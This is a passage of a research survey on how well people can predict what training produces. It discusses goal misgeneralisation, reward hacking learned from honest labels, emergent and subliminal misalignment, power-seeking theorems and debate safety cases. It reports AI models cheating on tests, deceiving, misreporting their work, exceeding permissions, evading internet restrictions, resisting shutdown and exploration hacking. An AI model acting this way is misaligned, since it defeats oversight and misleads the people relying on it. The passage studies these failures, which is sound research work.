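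Li and Liu forecast average accuracy on ten tests for models with up to 1 billion parameters from records of smaller models. Their average error was 1.6 percentage points, though they underestimated the strongest models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, reports that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy well if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. But *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of benchmark scores for a model with 12 billion parameters were useful only if the pilot models had at least about a hundredth of that model's training compute. If no pilot model shows an ability, this method can't forecast it, because there is no trend to fit.

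Lourie and colleagues suggest forecasting the loss and using it to predict a model's abilities. They rely on evidence that models with the same pre-training loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture, as long as the pre-training data are the same. This is the best argument for the loss as a predictor, but it applies to the loss value a run has reached, not to the loss function itself. It also applies only to overall scores. The models in the seed experiments by Van der Wal and colleagues had similar average scores but often differed on individual questions.

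### Behaviour in new situations

Good forecasts of behaviour in new situations are rare. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) comes closest. It used 255 transformers trained on three datasets to measure how performance gaps between test settings change with compute. Such a forecast requires someone to choose the test settings beforehand. Lourie and colleagues warn that the link between loss and ability breaks when the training data change, and Li and Liu list unfamiliar data mixtures and the detection of unreliable extrapolation as unsolved problems.

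In experiments on addition by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, the random seed often decided whether a network could add longer numbers than it was trained on, which makes this ability hard to forecast from ordinary measurements. Experts have also failed to predict what fine-tuned language models would do outside their training data.

### Are pilot runs enough?

Nearly all the successful forecasts used pilot runs, the architecture or the data, and often all three. This is arguably not a weakness for engineers, because they have that information. A run with 1 billion parameters uses about as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, so a thorough search at small scale is practical. Engineers also rarely need an exact forecast, because they usually only have to choose the better of two options.

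Zhao, Li and colleagues give some evidence for this reply. In one experiment, a code change took effect only after the part of the run that forecasters could see. Two language models that read a description of the change ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly, while predicting that the current leader would stay ahead was right only 46% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers used forecasts to choose which run in each group to continue. The gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best in its group was within 1% of the group's range, and the method used about a third less training compute than following the current leaders.

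The reply is convincing for choosing learning rates and budgeting compute, where a mistake shows up in the loss and costs money. It is weaker for rare failures and for abilities that appear only at full scale, because the pilot runs may show no sign of them. It is little help in arguments about a kind of system that nobody has trained yet, even at small scale.

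## Language models trained on correct examples that still went wrong

Engineers usually finish a language model by fine-tuning it on examples of the answers they want, using the same cross-entropy loss as in the multiplication experiments. In the studies below this loss usually fell as it should, so they are mostly evidence about which of several well-fitting models training selects and how that model behaves on new prompts, rather than about optimisation failure.

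### A coin at the end of the level

Researchers had already seen this kind of failure in game-playing agents. These agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which good results earn a numerical reward and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with a reward for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles.

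Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for something the designer didn't intend. The reward was correct in every level, but reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward didn't favour either. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the mistake rarer. An engineer could have noticed the ambiguity by looking at the levels, but couldn't have predicted from them which behaviour the agent would learn.

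### Honest answers that taught cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce a similar failure without changing the task between training and testing. They studied *reward hacking*, which here means writing code that passes a test without solving the problem.

Each task asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write a short function and listed a few test cases, one of them wrong. For example, one task asked for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. A correct function fails that test, so the only way to pass is to add a special case that returns 20 for those inputs.

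The researchers prepared the training data in three steps:

1. They collected answers under a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the task, that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the solution. The model cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept one that didn't cheat, using another language model as the judge. They also checked many answers by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
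3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with the cheating instruction deleted from the prompt.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompt, the cheating rate fell. Training on honest answers with the instruction removed produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheating answers. One reader called that comparison misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, which may have taught the model to cheat only when asked.

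The likely explanation is the model's written reasoning, which preceded the code in each example, because the loss was computed on both. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In the smallest-number task, the model wrote that it could add a condition to get around the wrong test, but then wrote a correct function. Most traces were less suspicious. Of ten that Azarbal drew at random, two were clearly suspicious and one was borderline.

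The labels were arguably imperfect, because the loss rewarded the model for reasoning about how to pass faulty tests. Azarbal and colleagues largely agree about the mechanism. They use "perfect" to describe only the final answers, and they conclude that developers may need to reward the right reasons as well as the right outcomes. They were surprised that the reasoning could influence the model more than the honest program at the end of every example.

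The objection also doesn't fully explain the result. The model with the lowest possible cross-entropy reproduces the mixture of texts in the data, and in these data every thought about passing a test led to an honest program. That model would think about the tests and never cheat. The trained model evidently learned the habit of thinking about tests from the 146 examples better than it learned to finish with an honest program. One reader suggested that the model's earlier training made its answers follow from its reasoning, so that more talk of passing tests led to more cheating.

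The training and test conditions also differed a little because, as one reader pointed out, the researchers filtered the answers in training but not in testing. Filtering removed every problem for which all ten answers involved cheating, so the model was never trained on an honest solution to the problems on which it was most likely to cheat.

The same loss and data had opposite effects on different starting models. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned other OpenAI models on the same examples from GPT-4o-mini. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often to begin with. Each model still ended up cheating more than it did when the instruction stayed in the prompt.

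To isolate the role of the reasoning, someone would have to train on the programs alone, or on reasoning that another model had rewritten. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable, and predicted that halving the share of reasoning traces that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. In later comments, Azarbal said the effect could come from the suspicious reasoning itself or from a hidden pattern that the cheating instruction leaves in everything the model writes, and nobody had cleanly separated the two. The team confirmed the effect only on this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it almost certainly doesn't explain why commercial models cheat today.

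Turner had suggested beforehand that perfect labels might still produce bad behaviour. He reasoned that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded answer, but concedes that his prediction was imprecise. Another researcher replied that many people would have given the actual outcome a reasonable probability if they had read a description of the experiment. That may well be true, but the description would have had to include the prompts and the reasoning traces, because the result could not be predicted from the loss function alone.

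### From insecure code to general hostility

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on answers that contained insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then wrote insecure code, as trained, but also gave toxic and harmful replies to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model. It didn't appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

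According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Experts surveyed before the finding was published hadn't expected it either. Their surprise is informative because anyone could have read the training examples, the loss is the standard one, and the starting models were already in wide use.

These examples were not correct in the way that Azarbal's were, since nobody wants insecure code from an assistant. But writing insecure code lowered the loss, and the models learned to do it. The surprise was in behavior that the examples didn't determine. A model that writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before fits the examples, and so does a model that behaves badly everywhere.

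Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found more misaligned behaviour on all six of its tests. The increase was 23.1 percentage points on deception and 19.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment scores fell in all four large models it tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family, after training on insecure code. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a study that found no misalignment in the smaller Qwen3-32B.

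Fine-tuning on harmless data can still produce some misaligned answers. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) fine-tuned models on two sets of unusual but benign preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. It then asked eight open questions 150 times each and had a language model grade the replies from 0 to 100. A reply counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. Of the coherent replies, 54 of 918 (5.9%) were misaligned after training on the aesthetic data, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on the scatological data. An earlier study had measured 4.0% after fine-tuning on deliberately misaligned code.

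Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found something similar with human-written text. They fine-tuned models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-voted answers led to more broad misalignment, but the highest-voted ones also led to some. One possible reason is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. Some of the harm would then come from losing earlier safety training, not from what the new examples teach.

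The results are sensitive to details of the data and the measurement. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a handful of good examples could reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. With lengths equalised, the models switched between good and bad behaviour as the researchers alternated the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the usual single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and can count a loss of ability as a change in behaviour. Models with similar rates can also misbehave in different ways. Rates of a few percent, including the 4.0% and 5.9% above, are therefore hard to compare between studies.

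### Why the broad solution is easier to reach

Soligo and colleagues investigated why training usually teaches the models to misbehave beyond the narrow domain of the examples. They could produce a narrowly misaligned model only by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other topics. Without the penalty, fine-tuning produced a broadly misaligned model, which reached a lower loss for a weight change of a given size and was less sensitive to disturbances of the weights. Gradient descent tends to favour solutions that need only a small weight change, as the margin theorems also suggest for simpler classifiers.

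Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to steer training towards better solutions without changing the loss. They used *LoRA*, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They first compared the final training loss with the model's behaviour on unrelated questions. In most cases, models with lower loss were more broadly misaligned, so an engineer could not have detected the problem from the training loss alone.

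Researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. A good alternative solution would show up as a run with both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than some other run. The largest such gap shrank towards zero as they evaluated more answers, so their schedules had not led to a usefully different solution.

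This evidence is limited because the search covered only one model, one dataset and one ingredient of training, and the researchers acknowledge that the runs may all have ended in the same minimum. Changing the optimiser, starting model or data might have more effect. Still, the comparison suggests that the broad solution is not the result of one unlucky run.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations on each test question before fine-tuning, and used them to fit a linear model that predicted how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The linear model explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Fitting it required the fine-tuned model's scores on some of the questions, so it could not have predicted emergent misalignment before the first experiment.

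### Traits that pass through number sequences

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an even less visible route from training data to behaviour, which they call *subliminal learning*. They give one language model, the teacher, a trait, for example with the instruction "You are obsessed with cats", and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then filter the output and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes students that sometimes name the cat as their favourite animal and even answer in cat puns.

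Like numbers, code and reasoning traces can carry a trait from teacher to student, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). In that paper's experiments, each new student was trained on the output of the last, and a trait that reached the first student weakened only slowly over the generations. Both harmless traits and misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student.

A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this is possible. Suppose that its answer to a "number question" is 2a + b and its answer to a "cat question" is b. The teacher starts at (0, 0) and learns to answer 1 to the cat question, which moves it to (0, 1). This also changes its answer to the number question from 0 to 1. Now train a student with gradient descent to copy only the number answer. The gradient always points along (2, 1), so the result depends on where the student starts:

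| Model | Parameters (a, b) | Number answer | Cat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Student with the teacher's start, before training | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The same student after training | (0.4, 0.2) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Student with a different start, before training | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| The same student after training | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | −0.6 |

Both students copy the number answer perfectly. The student that shares the teacher's starting point also picks up a fifth of the trait without seeing the cat question, while the other student moves slightly away from the trait. The setting (0.5, 0) would also fit the number question perfectly, with none of the trait, but gradient descent from (0, 0) doesn't reach it.

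Cloud and colleagues proved that something similar holds for networks in general. Let the teacher and student share the starting parameters θ₀, and let the teacher take a small step εd in the direction d that strengthens the trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about εJd, where J is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student lowers half the squared difference, its first step has the direction

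εJᵀJd.

The dot product of this step with the teacher's direction d is ε‖Jd‖², which can't be negative because ‖Jd‖² is a squared length. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst perpendicular to d, whatever the inputs are about. If d was the direction of steepest descent on a loss for the trait, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation. The guarantee fails if the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, because its slopes and the gap it has to close are then different.

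The argument covers a single small step, but real fine-tuning takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tests whether the agreement between the two directions lasts over a full training run, using small networks trained on handwritten digits with 100 random seeds. It concludes that the agreement persists and contributes to the transfer. Digit classifiers are very different from chat models, so this result supports the mechanism but doesn't prove that it operates in chat models.

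Starting the teacher and student from the same weights helps, but it may not be necessary. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) still describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that share neither their initial weights nor their training text, size or architecture. Its models had not yet been trained as chat assistants, and in one setting the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token, which contains far more information than sampled numbers.

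Researchers also disagree about the role of the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to the low-rank weights that LoRA adds, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* finds that neither those weights nor adaptive optimisers such as Adam are required. Both could be right about their own settings. LoRA might cause the effect in chat models trained on filtered numbers, even if the effect can also arise without it.

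The meaning of the text does not carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within a response or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. A person who inspects the dataset for references to cats will find nothing, and a filter that removes bad content may leave the trait intact. To predict the student's behaviour, a developer would need to know what the data contain, which model wrote them and under what instructions.

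In the reward hacking experiment, Azarbal and colleagues found the largest increase in cheating in GPT-4o-mini, the model that had written the examples, and suggested that subliminal transfer could be the reason. It can't be the whole reason if transfer needs the models to share a starting point, because training on the examples also led to more cheating in the other OpenAI models than training with the instruction left in place did.

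### What frontier developers have reported

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

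Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the model's progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. It also describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI plans to keep the base model and give it further reinforcement learning. A separate incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, involved a different model.

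At least three explanations fit these reports. The reward may have been misspecified, for example if graders rewarded finished tasks without noticing that the model had exceeded its permissions. The training data may have included too few tasks in which a careful assistant would stop and ask. Or the reward may have been correct in every training episode, but the model learned a general persistence that carried over to situations where it should have stopped, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run to the right.

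The trade-off with laziness doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, because they all predict that a more persistent model will overstep more often. The comparison with the previous model doesn't either, since successive models can differ in their data, rewards, size and length of training all at once. The plan for more reinforcement learning doesn't help, because it could involve a new reward, new tasks or just more steps.

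Azarbal raised the same difficulty about a model that cheated on tests run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers had argued that such cheating arises because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high reward, and cheating often does. Azarbal replied that the tests did not fully establish this, because a well-specified reward could also teach a model persistence that generalises into cheating.

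Developers could test these explanations with records that outsiders don't have. If the training logs show that the model overstepped its authority and still received a high reward, the reward is at least part of the cause. If they don't, developers could add tasks in which the right action is to ask for permission, and train again with the same reward. Repeating the original run with other random seeds would show how much of the behaviour was due to chance, though few developers could afford that at this scale. None of the three news reports describes the reward, the training tasks or a repeated run.

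## Safety arguments that assume training finds the best solution

One way to test a safety argument that relies on the best-scoring model is to replace "the best model" with "the model that training reaches" and see whether the conclusion still follows.

### Two ways to divide the alignment problem

A trained network might itself search through possible plans for one that scores well on an internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*. The *base objective* is the loss or reward that gradient descent uses to improve the network. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. This division suggests a simple argument for safety:

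1. The loss captures what the designers want.
2. The trained model pursues the loss as its own goal. *(Assumes the optimum.)*
3. Therefore, the trained model pursues what the designers want.

Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model can do well in training without aiming to minimize the loss. In their example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the agent may go to a door or to a red object. As with the CoinRun agents, the problem is which solution training selects.

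"Risks from Learned Optimization" is less cautious about optimisation failure. It claims that "given enough training", a mesa-optimiser should eventually score highly on its training data. The small transformers that got at most 1% of products right had failed to learn the task rather than learned a wrong goal, and neither outer nor inner alignment describes that failure. If training can't be assumed to find the optimum, the safety argument needs evidence that training reaches a low loss and that the resulting model has the intended goal.

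Another division drops the question of what the model pursues. It scores a whole policy, the rule that determines what a system does in every situation, including situations that never came up in training:

1. Every policy that scores close enough to the best is acceptable.
2. The policy that training produces scores close enough to the best. *(Assumes a near-optimum.)*
3. Therefore, the policy that training produces is acceptable.

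This argument can hold even if training is imperfect, because it assumes only that the policy is near-optimal, which someone has to prove. The difficulty is how close to optimal the policy must be. Suppose the score is an average over situations, and a policy acts perfectly except for one catastrophe per million situations. If a catastrophe loses one point, the policy scores only a millionth of a point below the best. A tester would need about three million random situations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

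The score must also cover situations nobody has sampled, which requires a model of the world. If that model's probability for any event can be off by up to one percentage point, the real chance of a catastrophe could be one point higher than calculated. That error would be far larger than a target of one in a million.

### The loss as a chisel

Alex Turner rejects the plan of writing down a perfect objective and building an AI that cares only about it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), he describes a loss function as a tool that chisels circuits into a network, with each gradient changing the network a little. The loss function therefore doesn't have to express the goals the AI should end up with. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, because this leads to the behaviour the trainer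 wants.

Turner also thinks an AI that cares about its score would be dangerous. For example, if an agent's objective is the number of diamonds an intelligent judge expects a plan to produce, the agent wants high estimates, not diamonds, so it has a reason to look for plans that fool the judge. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective can be fooled.

Turner supports this view with the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. The soldier isn't maximising the output of his brain's reward circuitry, although that circuitry helped form his values. Turner therefore describes human values as failures of inner alignment. The example shows that a learner can acquire values without adopting its reward as a goal. It is much weaker evidence that engineers could choose which values a network acquires, and Turner calls control over how an AI generalises the central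 unsolved problem.

Several experiments fit the view of a loss as a chisel, a tool for shaping the network. With an auxiliary loss on running sums, a small transformer learned to multiply, although the sums themselves were not the goal. SimSiam's loss is at its optimum when the output is constant and therefore useless, so an engineer who judged the method by that optimum would never have tried it.

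Turner had argued earlier that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents that mainly pursue their own reward. One reader agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies, but asked which imperfection would change the conclusion. The reader argued that if model A has a lower loss than model B, that is a strong reason to expect A, and that a system that understands the world well enough will tend to score better by choosing actions because they lead to reward than by trying to complete the task.

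Turner answered with an agent that has learned to collect raspberries worth 1 point and then meets a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If p is the probability that the agent enters the maze and always finds the blueberry there, its expected reward is 100p + (1 − p). Write p as e^z/(1 + e^z), where z is a parameter that training adjusts. The slope of the expected reward with respect to z is then

99·p(1 − p).

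The slope is about 25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.000001. It is zero at p = 0, because reward can't reinforce an action that the agent never takes. Turner added that an agent that understood its own training might deliberately avoid the maze to keep its preference for raspberries. Another reader objected that such an agent would also foresee the larger reward and pursue it. Neither side tested the example.

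Turner conceded that supervised learning is different, since every training example supplies the right answer and the model doesn't have to discover it. Fine-tuning language models on examples usually lowers their loss as expected, so comparing losses is a reasonable first guess at what this kind of training will produce. It still failed for four-digit multiplication, and it can't predict which of two behaviours a model will learn if both have the same loss, as when doing the task and seeking the reward earn the same score in every training episode.

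The claim that training will produce reward-seekers therefore also requires that some training episodes reward something other than the intended task, and that the agent sometimes takes the rewarded action in those episodes. Developers can check both in their training logs.

### Theorems about seeking power

Other arguments for danger rest on a theorem about the best policies for many different rewards:

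1. For most reward functions, the best policy stays alive and keeps its options open.
2. Training produces the best policy for its reward function. *(Assumes the optimum.)*
3. Therefore, for most reward functions, training produces a system that resists shutdown and keeps its options open.

Turner and colleagues proved a version of the theorem in 2021 for finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so most of these reward functions make it best to survive.

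Their paper then drops the assumption that training finds the best policy. Let A be a set of outcomes such as death, let B be a larger set such as the two fruits, and let θ be the setting that steers the agent, for example its reward function. A training process is *retargetable* from A to B if one fixed rearrangement of the rewards, such as swapping the values of death and the cherry, turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Each setting that favours A then has its own partner that favours B, so among all the rearrangements of a given setting, at least as many favour B as favour A. If n different rearrangements work and no two ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many favour B.

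A process can be retargetable without being optimal. Suppose training reaches the highest-valued outcome 60% of the time and otherwise ends in death, regardless of the rewards. When a fruit has the highest value, Pac-Man survives with probability 60%, so survival is still more likely than death under four of the six orders. If training instead defaults to death 60% of the time, death is more likely than survival under every order, and the theorem no longer applies. The argument can therefore tolerate quite imperfect training, but not a default that outweighs the effect of the reward.

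Turner and Tadepalli describe such a default in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too little to leave the first room, so the designer can't retarget it by changing the items' rewards. An algorithm that can reach three more rooms can be retargeted. If it stays in the first room for a key because the key is worth more than a sword in a later room, swapping the two values makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to retarget, which would make power-seeking more likely as training improves.

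The 2022 paper also warns that a reward function only loosely describes a trained agent's goals, because reward changes a network without ensuring that the network pursues reward in new situations. It labels as speculation the idea that different rewards would give agents different internal goals. It also says that the theorems don't prove anyone will build an AI that seeks power, and that they don't apply if training can't be retargeted. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes a similar prediction only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

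Applying the extended theorem to a real system requires showing that its training process is retargetable between the outcomes that matter. The evidence from language models is mixed. Azarbal and colleagues trained several models on the same examples, and cheating rose in some and fell in others. The starting model therefore had a large influence, but that isn't enough to show that a default outweighs the training signal.

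The word "most" leaves another gap, because it refers to reward functions and developers don't pick theirs at random. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning agents weren't dangerous in this way because they couldn't learn the necessary sequences of actions. That is less reassuring now, since an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training in September 2026.

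### Guarantees from debate

Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. One system proposes an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides the narrow point where the dispute ends. If the answer is a large program, for example, the dispute might end at which version of a library is installed, which a person can check quickly.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, turn this idea into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument has four premises:

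1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither could gain much by changing its policy. *(Assumes a near-optimum.)*
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting is safe despite that many errors.

Therefore, the system can't cause unacceptable harm. They also assume that human judges are mostly right about the points they decide.

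A proof of the second premise has to deal with *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a large number is prime. It can split the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that none contains a factor. Its opponent can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but finding the range with the factor may be infeasible. The dishonest debater can then win because nobody can locate the mistake.

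*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that a prover breaks its argument into subclaims and an estimator only gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim to debate further and earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will usually pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only 0.1, so hiding the mistake earns it little.

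The guarantee depends on how sensitive the argument is to small errors. The stability parameter ρ limits this sensitivity: if each subclaim has a probability of at most x of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρx. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, since overturning a quarter of the supporting studies would remove the majority. Let d be the depth of the debate. Two results hold:

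- An honest prover that knows the answers and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, against any estimator.
- For every prover, some estimator of limited size holds its average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small tolerance.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A further theorem states that the prover is right more than 95% of the time near an equilibrium, where neither player could gain even 0.00004 by switching strategies. The theorem also requires the prover to know the answers and have a stable argument on all but 0.004% of questions. At a depth of 10, the permitted gain falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

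The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training finds one. It constructs the estimator by gradient descent. Each step needs the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure "cannot be run". The estimator's maximum size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For six subclaims, this factor is about 262,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers can tell whether training succeeded from the prover's average payoff. A payoff well below 1/ρ^(d+1) does reveal a failure, because an honest prover with a stable argument never earns so little. But a high payoff could also come from a badly trained estimator. Let V be the payoff that the developers observe, and let β be the amount by which the best estimator of the permitted size would reduce it. The second result then gives

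P ≥ ρ^(d+1)·(V − η − β).

In the example, suppose that V is 0.0038 and η is 0.0001. If β is also 0.0001, the prover is right at least 92% of the time. If β is 0.002, the guarantee falls to 44%, and above 0.0037 there is no guarantee. This version of the argument works without an equilibrium because it requires only a limit on how much better the estimator could have been, and the prover can be far from its best strategy.

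Buhl and colleagues suggest a test for *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. They would freeze the prover, train the estimator further and see whether the prover's reward falls. The test is also relevant to β, because a fall in reward can reveal a poor estimator. A steady reward doesn't prove that the estimator is good, since the extra training may also stall, as it does on parity tasks, or may be in the middle of a long flat stretch.

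They acknowledge gaps in the support for the first premise. A mathematical proof would show that an efficient pair of debaters exists at the equilibrium, and diminishing returns and plausible outputs would suggest that training has converged to a local equilibrium. But they have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck in a local minimum, and they call their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle "mostly a hunch". They don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet.

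Their main protection against imperfect training is a setting that tolerates some mistakes. The AI works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper and is then reset. Debate scores every action, and the developers frequently retrain the system. Harm should require many bad actions, which a low error rate makes unlikely within one session.

An average error rate doesn't fully support that last step. A system that behaves perfectly in 999 sessions and badly throughout the thousandth can have the same 0.1% error rate as one whose mistakes are scattered across sessions. The sketch relies on frequent retraining to catch the bad session, so the retraining must work quickly. The argument would be stronger with a limit on errors per session.

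*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for straying from practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case helps engineers manage hazards throughout a system's life. Following that practice for debate would mean collecting evidence about the estimator and the error rate from early in training, instead of checking only whether the final loss has levelled off.

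### From unavoidable errors to a limit on optimisation

Imperfect training is itself a premise in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025). The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper's argument runs as follows:

1. A trained model almost never minimises the loss its designers had in mind.
2. That loss is itself only a proxy for what the designers want.
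3. Strong optimisation of a proxy can make the real goal worse. *(Assumes that training selects the highest-scoring models.)*
4. Nobody can work out in advance when this will start.
5. A capable agent with the wrong goal will resist correction, so the damage may be irreversible.
6. Therefore, developers need a principled limit on how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI.

The first premise rests on three standard sources of error. Suppose the lowest possible loss on real-world data is 0.10. The best model the network can represent has a loss of 0.12, the model that fits the training data best has 0.15, and the model training produces has 0.16. The approximation error is then 0.02, the estimation error 0.03 and the optimisation error 0.01. The optimisation error can be negative, contrary to what Maier and colleagues say, because a run that stops early sometimes does better on new data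 than the model that fits the training data best. The broader premise is still sound, since real networks never reach zero error on everything.

But a nonzero error may be tiny, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Maier and colleagues draw from mathematical work on Goodhart's law. They imagine a distribution of models that training could produce, select only those above some proxy score, and steadily raise that threshold. The result depends on how the gap between the proxy and the goal behaves among the highest-scoring models.

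Suppose that there are 10,000 possible models, half of them good. Good models score 1 and bad ones 0, except that 1% of all models have a flaw in their evaluation that adds between 10 and 1,000 points. The table gives the share of good models among those kept:

| Models kept | Flaws equally common in good and bad models | Flaws only in bad models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Highest-scoring half | 99% | 98% |
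| Highest-scoring 1% | about 50% | 0% |

In both cases, moderate selection helps, but extreme selection undoes the benefit. Extreme selection does worse than no selection only when the flaws are concentrated in bad models. More generally, if the gap is statistically independent of the goal, selecting high scores never lowers the average goal below its starting value. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover specific families of distributions, but they think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because a proxy leaves so much of what people want unconstrained.

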